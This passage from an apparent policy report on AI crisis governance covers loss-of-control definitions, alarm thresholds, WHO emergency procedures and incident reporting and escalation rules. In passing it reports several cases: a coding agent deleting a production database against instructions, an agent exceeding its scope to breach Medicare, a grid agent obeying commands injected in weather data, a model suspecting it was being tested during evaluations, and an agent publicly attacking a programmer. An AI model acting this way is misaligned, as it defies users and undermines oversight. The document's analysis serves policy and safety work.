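An agreed definition probably matters most for loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the existing definitions and found several differences. Some writers think that only an AI more intelligent than humans could escape control, while others think any sufficiently capable AI could. They also disagree about whether an event counts as loss of control if people can regain it.

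Stix and colleagues mention a real case in which an AI coding system wiped a company's production database after its user had told it not to change anything. Whether this was loss of control depends on the definition:

| Source of the definition | What it requires | Was the deletion loss of control? |
|---|---|---|
| US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Any of several failures, such as acting against instructions or beyond the intended scope | Yes |
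| The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | People lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Arguably yes |
| RAND (Somani and colleagues) | Oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic consequences | Probably not |
| *International AI Safety Report* | AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control" | No |

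The Medicare breach would divide them in the same way. The agent went beyond what its designers intended, but nothing suggests that OpenAI could not switch it off.

Stix and colleagues propose three degrees of loss of control to reconcile the definitions. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction. They place the line between the first two at losses of about $1.4 billion, which is the Homeland Security threshold for attacks on data, adjusted for inflation.

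The degrees are based on few scenarios. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, and the least damaging is estimated to cost $30 billion. None of the 12 is a deviation, though deviations are the kind that has already happened. Stix and colleagues describe the boundaries between degrees as inexact, and the middle degree is so broad that it includes both a bad cyberattack and a world war. The scheme is meant to measure both severity and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm, but they used the same dollar estimate for both. The scheme therefore cannot identify an event that is mild but very hard to stop.

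Still, the degrees address a real problem. Stix and colleagues worry about officials "crying wolf". If a government announces a loss of control whenever a coding tool deletes a database, people will come to see the danger as speculative and may ignore the announcement that matters. Under a very strict definition, a government would declare a loss of control only when there was no clear path to regaining it. Responders would learn this by trying and failing, and by then a declaration may be too late to help. With separate degrees, a government can report a deviation promptly without suggesting that humanity is at risk.

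### Weighing a false alarm against a missed crisis

Officials will usually have to decide before they know what is happening. They can use a simple rule from decision theory to work out how sure they need to be. Let p be the probability that the event is a real crisis, F the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from missing a real crisis. The rule assumes that correct decisions cause no loss.

- If officials declare a crisis, they are wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F.
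- If they do not declare, they are wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p × M.

Declaring is cheaper when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M. Adding p × F to both sides turns this into F < p × (F + M). Officials should therefore declare when

**p > F / (F + M)**

Suppose, for illustration, that a missed crisis does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. Officials should then declare a crisis once its probability exceeds 5 per cent, even though an alarm at that level would probably be false.

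Suppose that three ministers accept their experts' estimate of 3 per cent. The first puts M at 19 and waits. The second thinks a missed crisis would be worse than that and puts M at 99, which lowers the threshold to 1 per cent, so she wants to declare at once. The third puts M at 4, which raises the threshold to 20 per cent, so he would still wait if the estimate rose to 18 per cent. They agree about the evidence, so more evidence may not end the argument. They would do better to argue about M before the event, when they have time.

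The rule fails for the worst cases. Stix and colleagues put the cost of human extinction at about $550 trillion. If a false alarm cost $1 billion and a declaration could prevent extinction, the rule would require a declaration at a probability of about 1 in 550,000. Nobody can estimate probabilities that small, so almost any rumour would be enough to justify a declaration.

M should also include only the damage that a declaration would prevent. If nothing can be done about an event, failing to declare a crisis does little harm. The rule also treats the decision as final, but officials can often wait an hour for a test result.

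Officials who declare a crisis when its probability is exactly 5 per cent will be wrong 19 times out of 20, and after a few false alarms the public may also stop listening. Governments can reduce this problem by setting a separate threshold for each measure. Waking a group of experts at night does very little harm, so a small probability is enough to justify it, but disconnecting a model that runs hospitals and power stations requires much stronger evidence.

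### Who could make the decision

F and M also depend on whose losses are counted. An AI company is usually the first to learn of an incident. But a false alarm could bring it lawsuits and lose it customers, while most of the damage from a missed crisis falls on other people. If the company counts only its own losses, M might be 1 instead of 19, and the company would stay silent until the probability of a crisis passed 50 per cent. Companies should have to report what they know, but they are badly placed to decide whether an incident is a crisis.

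AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, have the expertise to judge whether an event is a crisis. But as The Future Society points out, governments set them up to give technical support, not to supervise anyone. Companies voluntarily let the institutes test models before release, and might stop if the institutes could declare emergencies involving those models. Regulators with legal powers often lack the technical knowledge to use them. The obvious arrangement is for an institute to advise and a minister to decide, with the procedure written down beforehand because confusion about who is in charge wastes time.

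A national government may hesitate to declare a crisis that embarrasses a leading domestic company, especially if most of the victims live abroad. An international body could consider the harm to every country, but it would depend on governments and companies for information. No international body has the power to declare an AI crisis, though one official has a comparable power in public health.

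### How the WHO declares an international emergency

The International Health Regulations are binding rules on how countries detect and report threats to public health. The WHO's member states adopted them at the World Health Assembly in 1969 to stop the spread of six diseases (Congressional Research Service, *International Health Regulations Amendments*). After the SARS outbreak of 2003 exposed the rules' weaknesses, member states rewrote them in 2005 to cover any serious event, including one with an unknown cause.

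The process starts in the country where the event occurs. Officials there work through four questions in Annex 2 of the Regulations:

- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notification. A country with too little information to answer the questions should keep the WHO informed, according to the current text of the Regulations reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024). The WHO generally does not share these reports with other countries until it declares an emergency, which makes early reporting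 less risky.

The WHO's Director-General then decides whether the event is a "public health emergency of international concern". The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through the spread of disease, and be one that may require a coordinated international response. The Director-General first consults the affected country. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the matter goes forward without the country's consent. A committee of outside experts gives its opinion, but the Director-General makes the decision. After a declaration, the WHO issues temporary recommendations on matters such as screening and travel. These are not binding and expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

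An Ebola outbreak in 2026 shows the procedure at its fastest. On 15 May a laboratory in Kinshasa confirmed the Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola virus, in samples from the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *Ebola Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak*. Early on 17 May the Director-General declared an international emergency. The WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the reasons. The province at the centre of the outbreak had only eight confirmed cases, but 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive. Two travellers with no apparent link to each other had fallen ill in Uganda's capital. These signs pointed to a much larger outbreak than had been detected, and there was no approved vaccine. The announcement also listed a case in Kinshasa that turned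 out to be negative, and the WHO corrected it the same day.

The Director-General declared the emergency before convening the expert committee. WHO (2026) noted at a press briefing three days later that no Director-General had done this before. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the decision. In terms of the rule above, the Director-General judged that M was very large and did not wait for p to rise.

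The early declaration did not stop the epidemic. In August the committee expressed "grave concern" about its rapid growth, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). Armed conflict and distrust of the authorities obstructed the response, and basic measures such as contact tracing reached too few people. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths in the country by 17 November.

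### Criticism and the 2024 amendments

Critics have more often accused the WHO of acting too late. In the West African Ebola epidemic, it declared an emergency in August 2014, more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak. In January 2020, the expert committee was divided over the new coronavirus, and the Director-General waited another week before declaring an emergency. COVID-19 showed that the international health rules had "considerable deficits", according to *Post-Pandemic Reform Discussions in International Health Law* (2024).

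Another criticism is that the declaration is all or nothing. There was no official level between routine monitoring and a global alarm, so a divided committee had no middle option. In 2020 its members suggested creating one. The alarm can also hurt the country that reported the outbreak, so a country that expects a travel ban has a reason to report late. In May 2026 the WHO told governments not to close their borders, because such measures come from fear and push travellers towards unmonitored crossings.

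In June 2024 the World Health Assembly amended the Regulations, and the changes took effect in September 2025. They created a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", which has to meet four conditions in addition to those for an international emergency:

- The disease has spread widely in several countries.
- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption.
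- It requires rapid and enhanced international action, involving the whole of government and society.

For each of the first three conditions, a high risk is enough. The definition combines three of the four tests for a crisis: size of harm, capacity and need for help across borders. But adding a level above the existing one does little to prevent late declarations. A lower, less alarming level would have been more useful for that. The Congo epidemic had about 5,000 reported cases in August and did not qualify as a pandemic emergency.

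The amendments also made smaller changes. If a country refuses the WHO's help in assessing an event, the WHO now "should", rather than "may", tell other countries what it knows when the risk is great enough. The World Health Assembly's resolution, *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), also asked the WHO to develop a risk assessment method for deciding whether an event is an emergency. The NUS Centre for International Law's *The New IHR Amendments 2024* (2024) expects the changes to improve countries' capacities gradually at best. The US State Department praised the amendments in June 2024, but a new administration rejected them a year later. An AI framework would face the same risk of losing US support, with the added difficulty that many of the leading developers are American.

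### What would carry over to AI

Much of the procedure would suit AI because officials can answer four plain questions within a day, one named person decides, and the recommendations expire unless someone renews them. The Medicare breach would have met the criteria in an adapted version of Annex 2, since it was unusual and the same agent could have broken into websites in other countries.

However, 48 hours of consultation is too long when an AI agent can break into a server within hours. An AI authority might also have to consult a government that other countries suspect of an attack, whereas disease outbreaks rarely raise the question of guilt.

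The biggest difference is that AI companies, not governments, hold most of the evidence. The Health Regulations bind only states, so an equivalent for AI would work only if each state required its companies to report to it. With a 24-hour deadline at both stages, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by mid-August, almost four weeks before OpenAI's email. But such a deadline starts only when someone assesses the event, so it would not have shortened the weeks OpenAI took to notice what its agent had done.

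## Early warning: detecting hazards and getting them reported

A 24-hour deadline does nothing until someone notices the danger. Word of it then has to reach a person who can act.

In the grid example, an engineer is the first to notice that the agent sometimes obeys commands hidden in weather data. She tells her manager, who asks the security team whether the flaw is real. The team reproduces it and informs the company's lawyers. They write to a regulator, who has to find out which grid operators use the agent and warn them, since only an operator can disconnect it. If each of these five handovers has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, independently of the others, the warning arrives only 59 per cent of the time. A second, independent route with the same odds would raise this to 83 per cent, so it is worth having several sources of warning even if none of them is reliable.

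### What each source can reveal

| Source | What it can reveal | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Test results, records of use and the behaviour of unreleased models | Harm that happens outside their own systems |
| Companies that use AI | Effects on customers and services | The cause, and whether other users have the same fault |
| Outside researchers | How released models behave under testing | Unreleased models and private records |
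| Whistleblowers | What a company knows and has chosen not to disclose | Problems outside their own part of the company |
| Cyber agencies | Break-ins, and patterns across many victims | Hazards that have not yet led to an attack |
| Incident databases | Patterns across years and countries | Anything that nobody has reported or published |
| Journalists and courts | Facts that companies would prefer to hide | Hazards that have no victim yet |

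Governments currently depend on the slowest ways of learning about AI incidents. According to The Future Society, these incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. Lawsuits come too late to warn of a hazard, because someone must already have been harmed.

Developers can get the earliest warnings, because they can test a model before anyone else uses it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary set of rules that asks companies building the most capable models to sort dangerous capabilities into tiers. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, companies that follow the code also have to estimate when they might build a model beyond the highest tier, so that authorities can plan for it. Between full tests, they run lighter ones at fixed points, such as when the computing power used in training passes a certain amount. A Chinese framework from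 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI uses "yellow lines" for the same purpose. A model that approaches one needs more safeguards and oversight before work continues.

After release, developers have records of how people use the model. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, a count no clinic could have made. But a developer that sees its model help someone with a biological weapon will probably not learn whether that person built it.

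The companies that deploy a model, by contrast, see the damage but not its cause. Their contracts with developers often contain confidentiality clauses that stop the two sides from comparing data, so each can plausibly blame the other. Regulators could require an exception for safety information. The Future Society also suggests adding standard codes for AI to the reports that public health services already collect, which would be much cheaper than building a new system.

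Outside researchers can test a public model without the developer's cooperation. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, tested fifteen code-writing models from three Chinese developers and rated two of them high risk. Researchers cannot do this with models that companies use only internally, such as the agent that broke into Medicare, and dangerous behaviour often appears first in these models.

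Employees do know about internal models, but they may lose their jobs if they speak out. The Future Society recommends that whistleblower laws cover harms that employees foresee as well as harms that have happened, and that non-disclosure agreements not stop anyone from reporting such hazards to the authorities. It also wants companies to give employees a way to bypass managers who do not respond. In the grid example, the engineer could then reach the regulator in one step instead of four. The regulator would need someone who can tell her warning from an ordinary workplace grievance.

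Cyber agencies can compare many victims, which is how the British agency noticed the rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026. They are worse at finding a single quiet intrusion, and Australia's agency did not find the one at Medicare. Incident databases are mostly useful for spotting patterns that emerge over months. India has announced a national one, and The Future Society wants governments to require companies and public bodies to contribute to such databases.

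### What developers' own monitoring can miss

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims the company did not intend) was low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training.

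In the same review, METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR also wrote that, based on non-public examples, it thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government that relied only on published evidence could therefore be too optimistic, so official reviewers need access to confidential material.

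Testing is also difficult because models may suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 per cent of cases in an alignment evaluation. This does not prove that the model behaves worse when it has no such suspicion, but testers can no longer assume that their results show how it behaves in ordinary use.

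### Why the best-informed have the least reason to report

Developers see most hazards first but have little reason to report them. According to The Future Society, a company that discloses a hazard can expect damage to its reputation, lawsuits and attention from regulators. The benefits of an early warning go mostly to other people.

Suppose disclosing a hazard would cost a company $10 million. If it stays silent, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone else will reveal the hazard, which would cost it $50 million. The expected cost of silence is $5 million, so a company that cares only about money will say nothing. It would disclose if the chance of discovery were above 20 per cent. Customers and competitors would eventually notice a fault in most products, but a hazard in an unreleased model may be visible only in the developer's own records.

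Some companies do more testing than they disclose. Zhang and colleagues mention reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tested whether its models could copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but did not publish the results.

If the legal deadline for reporting an incident starts when a company becomes aware of it, the company can also reduce its duties by monitoring less carefully. To prevent this, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or policing, to monitor them after sale. But the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027.

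### Reporting duties in December 2026

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | How fast | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches; longer for other harms | Yes |
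| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The authority in the country where the incident occurred or, for some systems, the AI Office | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 days for a death; 15 days otherwise | Formally since 2 August 2026, but with little practical effect yet |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, a suitable public authority such as the police | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; 15 days otherwise | Since 1 January 2026 |
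| New York's RAISE Act | Large AI developers | State authorities | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

The Code's deadlines bind only companies that have signed it. Other providers must still comply with Article 55, but they have to show their compliance in some other way.

Sources conflict about whether Article 73 applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the Omnibus postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems, which could easily be read to include incident reporting. But *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), an unofficial copy of the provision, still gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date.

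The legal text supports the August date. The Omnibus postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it follows the Act's general starting date, which the Omnibus did not change. The *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, confirms this.

In practice, though, the duty currently applies to almost nothing, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have been postponed. When those rules take effect, the Act will cover high-risk systems already on the market only if their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A provider whose hiring software causes harm today could therefore argue, probably correctly, that Article 73 does not require it to report the harm.

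The European Commission's *Article 73* still has some good features. It lets a provider send an incomplete report first and complete it later, which helps because a company that waits until it understands an incident will usually report it late. The provider must also tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could hide the cause. Once notified of an incident, the authorities have seven days to take appropriate measures, which is reasonable for a faulty product but far too long for an attack that is still spreading.

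The rules for passing on reports are less well designed. When the AI Office receives a report, the Omnibus requires it to inform the member state where the provider or its legal representative is located. If an American company with a representative in Ireland sells a system that injures people in Poland, the AI Office has to inform Ireland, but that provision does not require it to inform Poland.

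Some governments are not ready to receive reports. Member states had until August 2025 to appoint supervisory authorities. About a year later, FPF's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) found that only five countries had formally notified the Commission of a contact point: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had done so provisionally. The Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73, which was also due in August 2025.

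None of the four rules would have required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. They also mostly apply only after harm has occurred, so a company that discovers a hazard in time to prevent the harm may have no duty to tell anyone.

### The OECD's form and news monitor

If every country designs its own reporting form, officials may not realise that two reports describe the same flaw. The OECD's common reporting framework is meant to solve this. Its 29 criteria cover matters such as what happened, who suffered harm and what kind of system was involved. Countries can build these criteria into their own laws and still compare reports. The European Commission wants its rules to fit with the framework (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

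The OECD also runs the AI Incidents Monitor, which automatically collects news reports of AI incidents and hazards. This is a cheap way to follow trends across many countries, and it does not depend on companies choosing to report. But it can find only what journalists have already published, so it could not have picked up the Medicare breach before Albanese announced it.

Neither is an alarm system, and the OECD did not design them as one. The framework sets no deadline, does not oblige companies to report, and assigns no one to read reports as they arrive. Its form suits a record that researchers will study later. An official who gets an urgent call needs to know other things first, such as whether the incident is still going on and who can stop it. Governments could keep the OECD's form for the full report and add a much shorter one for companies to send first, with a phone number that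 someone at the company will answer.

### Why most alarms will be false

Even a good warning system will produce mostly false alarms, because very few hazards lead to a crisis. In an invented example, an office receives 1,000 hazard reports in a year, 5 of which describe true precursors of a crisis. Its analysts recognise 90 per cent of the true precursors, but they also raise the alarm for 5 per cent of the other reports. About 50 of their 54 alarms would therefore be false.

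The analysts will catch 4.5 of the 5 precursors on average. They will also raise false alarms on 5 per cent of the other 995 reports, or about 50. So only about 8 per cent of their alarms, 4 or 5 out of some 54, will be real.

| | True precursors | Harmless hazards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |
| Alarms after the first check | 4.5 | about 50 | about 54 |
| Alarms after a second check | about 4 | about 2.5 | about 6.5 |

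An official who knew only that the analysts were "90 per cent accurate" might shut down a hospital's AI system on the first alarm, but about eleven in twelve such alarms would be false. If officials treated a missed crisis as 19 times as bad as a false alarm, they would declare a crisis whenever its probability exceeded 5 per cent, which would mean 54 declarations a year. It is much better for the first alarm to trigger only a second check.

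A second check with the same accuracy would leave between 6 and 7 alarms, of which about 4 would be real. Officials could take every one seriously. But the second check also rejects some true precursors, so the office now misses about one in five instead of one in ten. It should therefore keep watching the cases it rejects, and grid operators can have staff on standby while they wait for the result of the second check.

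These figures also hold only if the two checks' errors are independent. If both teams read the same summary from the developer, the second will tend to repeat the first one's errors. An AI security institute could instead try to reproduce the behaviour, while a cyber agency looks for signs that someone has already exploited the flaw.

Checking alarms does not take many people. If two specialists each spend three days on an alarm, 54 alarms take 324 working days, or about one and a half full-time jobs. Round-the-clock cover takes more people, because a week has 168 hours. Keeping even one person at the desk requires at least five staff, allowing for holidays and illness.

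The office's workload would grow quickly if companies protected themselves by reporting everything. With 10,000 reports and still only 5 true precursors, the office would have about 504 alarms and need about fourteen specialists to check them. Fewer than 1 in 100 of these alarms would be real, so more reporting improves early warning only if the office can rank the reports it receives.

### Should reporting be compulsory?

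The case for voluntary reporting is that companies share more when they do not fear the regulator. Compulsory reporting can produce empty reports filed only to comply with the law. The experts The Future Society brought together raised this problem, but they also expected purely voluntary systems to miss serious harms, because companies fear lawsuits and damage to their reputation. Some companies also fear that sharing information with competitors would break antitrust law.

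Voluntary reporting is too weak for serious incidents. Companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason not to report, so the reports would come mainly from companies that were already careful. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach without a clear duty to do so, but only after weeks of delay.

The main objection to compulsory reporting is that punishment discourages disclosure, but that depends on what the law punishes. In the earlier example, disclosure cost the company $10 million and silence had an expected cost of $5 million. A $100 million fine for concealment would raise the expected cost of silence to 10 per cent of $150 million, or $15 million, so the company would report.

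Now suppose the regulator also fines the company $20 million for the incident itself, however it comes to light. Disclosure then costs $30 million, while silence costs 10 per cent of $170 million, or $17 million, so the company would again stay silent. The objection therefore holds for fines for incidents, but not for fines for concealment. A safe harbour, which is a legal promise not to punish those who report promptly, would cancel the $20 million fine for a company that came forward, making disclosure cheaper again.

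Aviation has used this approach for decades. Gomez and colleagues note that the international rules on accident investigation require countries to investigate near misses without assigning blame. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If they report within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation.

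The comparison with aviation has limits. Airlines want to hear about near misses because a crash is impossible to hide and can ruin them. An AI company may be able to conceal a near miss indefinitely, and the next incident may harm another company's customers instead. American pilots are also protected as individuals, whereas a safe harbour for AI would mostly protect large companies. The safe harbour should therefore cover only prompt and honest reports, and it should not stop victims from claiming compensation or regulators from ordering repairs.

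The EU's Code of Practice contains a milder version, under which reporting an incident does not count as admitting wrongdoing. The Future Society also proposes an intermediary like those that banks and power companies use to share information about cyberattacks. It would collect reports from several companies and pass on the lessons without naming anyone. Anonymity would work well for near misses, where the lesson matters more than who was involved, but not in an emergency, when responders need to know immediately which system to disconnect.

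The best arrangement is probably to require reports of serious incidents, punish concealment heavily and protect companies that report quickly. Reporting near misses can stay voluntary at first, with the same protection. But fines for concealment have little effect if nobody discovers it. The Omnibus lets the AI Office inspect companies' premises, order them to keep records and demand access to their AI systems, at least for the systems it supervises. The Office can also impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate. Inspectors still need to know where to look, and a protected employee, such as the engineer in the grid example, is most likely to tell them.

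## Sorting reports: which incidents need an international response

Most reports that reach a national office will not concern any other country. To identify those that do, officials need escalation criteria, which are rules for deciding which incidents they must pass to a higher or international authority. Gomez and colleagues found no workable criteria for escalating AI incidents internationally, so they wrote some. They started with 27 features that existing laws, incident databases and emergency rules use to assess incidents, and kept those that are relevant to the decision, have a precedent in other fields and can be judged early. They dropped intent, for example, because officials seldom know it at first and a country needs the same help whether an incident was an attack or an accident.

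### The eight criteria

The procedure has eight questions in a fixed order and three possible outcomes. If assessors escalate an incident, governments mobilise a joint response. If they issue an alert, other countries receive information or offers of support. If they discard it, nothing happens internationally, though national authorities may continue to work on it.

| Step | Question | What follows |
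|---|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Was AI a cause? | Discard if the answer is a confident no |
| 2. Scope | Does the system belong to an exempt field, such as defence? | Continue, because no field is exempt |
| 3. Immediate danger | Has one of three especially dangerous events happened? | Escalate if yes |
| 4. Pattern | Do recent incidents share its root cause? | If yes, assess them together |
| 5. Severity | Is there severe harm in a recognised category? | Escalate if yes |
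| 6. Spread | Does the harm cross borders, or does stopping it need action abroad? | Escalate or alert, depending on the details |
| 7. Irreversible harm | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Escalate if yes |
| 8. Near miss | Could a narrowly avoided severe incident happen elsewhere? | Alert if yes, otherwise discard |

Assessors also record how confident they are in their answer on causation. A yes moves the case forward even if it is uncertain. If the answer is an uncertain no, assessors should keep the case open and look for more evidence.

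Three dangers lead straight to escalation, even if there is no harm yet. A model may have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Someone may have stolen the weights of a dangerous model, with no confirmation that the copies are contained. Or the developer may be unable to confirm that it can correct or shut down its system. In such cases there is little time, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. The shutdown condition should be reworded so that assessors consider whether anybody can stop the system, not just the developer. No developer can shut down copies of a model that anyone may download, so on a literal reading every incident involving such a model would escalate.

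If there is no immediate danger, assessors look for recent incidents with the same root cause, which can be of three kinds:

- **Technical:** the same model, dataset or other component, within about 30 days.
- **Contextual:** the same kind of use or the same group of users, within about 60 days.
- **Capability:** the same behaviour in unrelated models, such as flattering users who hold false beliefs, within about 90 days.

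They add up the harm from related incidents and treat them as a single incident. A company can check for shared components by itself, but only a central office with reports from several companies could reliably spot the other patterns.

Assessors then rate the harm in each of ten categories, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy and democratic norms, on a five-level scale from the MIT AI Risk Repository. A rating of 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") in any category triggers escalation, even if the whole incident took place in one country. This is a weakness because level 4 includes serious and potentially lasting harm to individuals, so a bad injury caused by software that only one hospital uses could set off an international response. The nuclear rules that governments adopted after Chernobyl avoid this problem by requiring a state to notify others if radiation could cross a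 border, regardless of how severe the accident is at home. The seven-level scale for nuclear accidents serves only to inform the public.

Below level 4, confirmed harm in two or more countries is enough to escalate. If the harm is still spreading across a border, assessors escalate when stopping it requires action abroad or when the damage is irreversible, and otherwise issue an alert. They also ask whether the affected country can cope. If it cannot, they escalate under one version of Gomez and colleagues' procedure, but another passage mentions only an alert. Officials would struggle to judge this quickly anyway, because countries publish nothing for AI comparable to the annual reports WHO members make on 15 public health capacities.

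The question about irreversible harm applies to incidents that have stopped spreading. Suppose an AI agent at a weather centre erases decades of flood records that neighbouring countries use to keep their dams safe. Assessors estimate D, the share of the damage that nobody can undo, where 0 means all of it can be undone and 1 means none can. At first they use the highest value that fits the evidence. If nobody knows whether backups exist, D is 1. If staff later find copies of 70 per cent of the records, D falls to 0.3. Starting high is sensible because a country that stands down too early may lose the chance to act.

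### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested the procedure on ten cases, chosen to cover four high-risk areas (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and manipulation or psychological harm) and to include unusual cases likely to cause trouble. They took each case through the questions and noted where it stopped and what information was missing. Then they changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

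| Incident | Outcome | Deciding step |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers use Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Severity |
| Users of the chatbot Grok create sexualised images of real people | Escalate | Spread |
| Chatbots contribute to psychosis and suicidal thoughts | Escalate | Spread |
| Russian military intelligence funds an AI-assisted influence campaign | Escalate | Severity |
| Russian-linked websites plant propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Severity |
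| Researchers find an exposed database of AI agent accounts | Alert | Near miss |
| An AI agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its code | Alert | Near miss |
| Police in India stop an alleged ricin plot | Discard | Causation |
| OpenAI does not warn police about a user who later carries out a shooting | Discard | Causation |
| Israel's military reportedly uses AI to choose targets | Discard | Scope |

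In the espionage case, Anthropic discovered in September 2025 that a Chinese-linked group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, against critical infrastructure in several countries. The agent scouted targets, searched for vulnerabilities, wrote attack code and extracted data, while people stepped in only for key decisions. AI was clearly a cause. None of the immediate dangers applied, because the hackers had not stolen the model or sought a weapon of mass destruction, and Anthropic was able to stop them. The assessors knew of no earlier incident to group with it. They found harm to infrastructure and privacy, and they escalated the incident at level 4 because the campaign had compromised critical systems in several countries.

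A level 3 rating would have led to the same result, because the harm in several countries would have triggered escalation at the next step. But the result relies on Anthropic's own account. The company built the model, detected and investigated the campaign, and published the findings. Outside researchers could not verify its main claims.

In January 2026, researchers from the security company Wiz took less than three minutes to get into a database belonging to Moltbook, an online platform for AI agents. They found about 35,000 email addresses, thousands of private messages and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords. An intruder could have taken over agents, some of which had permission to make payments. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz.

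The assessors were less sure that AI had caused this incident, because it was as much an ordinary security lapse as an AI failure. They found no immediate danger or earlier pattern, and judged that nothing was spreading across borders or causing permanent harm in other countries. They rated the harm to privacy and finances at only level 2 or 3. The assessment still led to an alert on near-miss grounds, because criminals with the tokens could have caused level 4 or 5 harm and other agent platforms might have the same weakness.

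An alert seems right, but the rules make it hard to justify one. Confirmed harm in two countries means escalation, and the victims of an online platform almost certainly live in more than one country, so the incident would qualify if exposing 35,000 email addresses counts as harm to privacy. The question about spread needs a minimum level of harm, or a trivial data leak will qualify. The assessors also could not check whether somebody had copied the tokens before Wiz arrived, since only Moltbook has the access logs.

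The Medicare breach would probably also have led to an alert. OpenAI could still control its agent, the intrusion was over and the damage was slight, but the same agent could have broken into more sensitive systems elsewhere. An alert in August would have given other governments a reason to check their own servers.

### Should the ricin case have stayed open?

In November 2025, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested people over an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. They seized chemicals and found signs that the suspects had scouted targets. No public evidence showed that AI had helped, so the assessors discarded the case at the first question. One of the accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology and may not have needed AI's help.

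By their own rule, they should have kept the case open. Nobody had shown that AI played no part, and the rule for an uncertain no is to look for more evidence. The stakes were also unusually high, because if a chatbot had given expert help with making the poison, the case would have gone straight to escalation, the highest outcome, instead of receiving the lowest. The evidence might have been in the suspect's chat history, which the Indian authorities and OpenAI could have examined.

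Gomez and colleagues wonder whether the procedure needs a "hold for investigation" status. It needs one at least for suspected weapons of mass destruction. Someone would have to be responsible for each open case and set a date for deciding it, or officials would use the status to put off awkward decisions. A hold need not alarm anyone, because it would only require a government to ask the developer a specific question.

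### Waiting for harm, and judging incidents singly

Gomez and colleagues compare the criteria with the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 and find four faults in current rules. The rules are mostly triggered by confirmed harm, apply to incidents one at a time, use some thresholds that nobody can measure, and treat continuing harms as single events.

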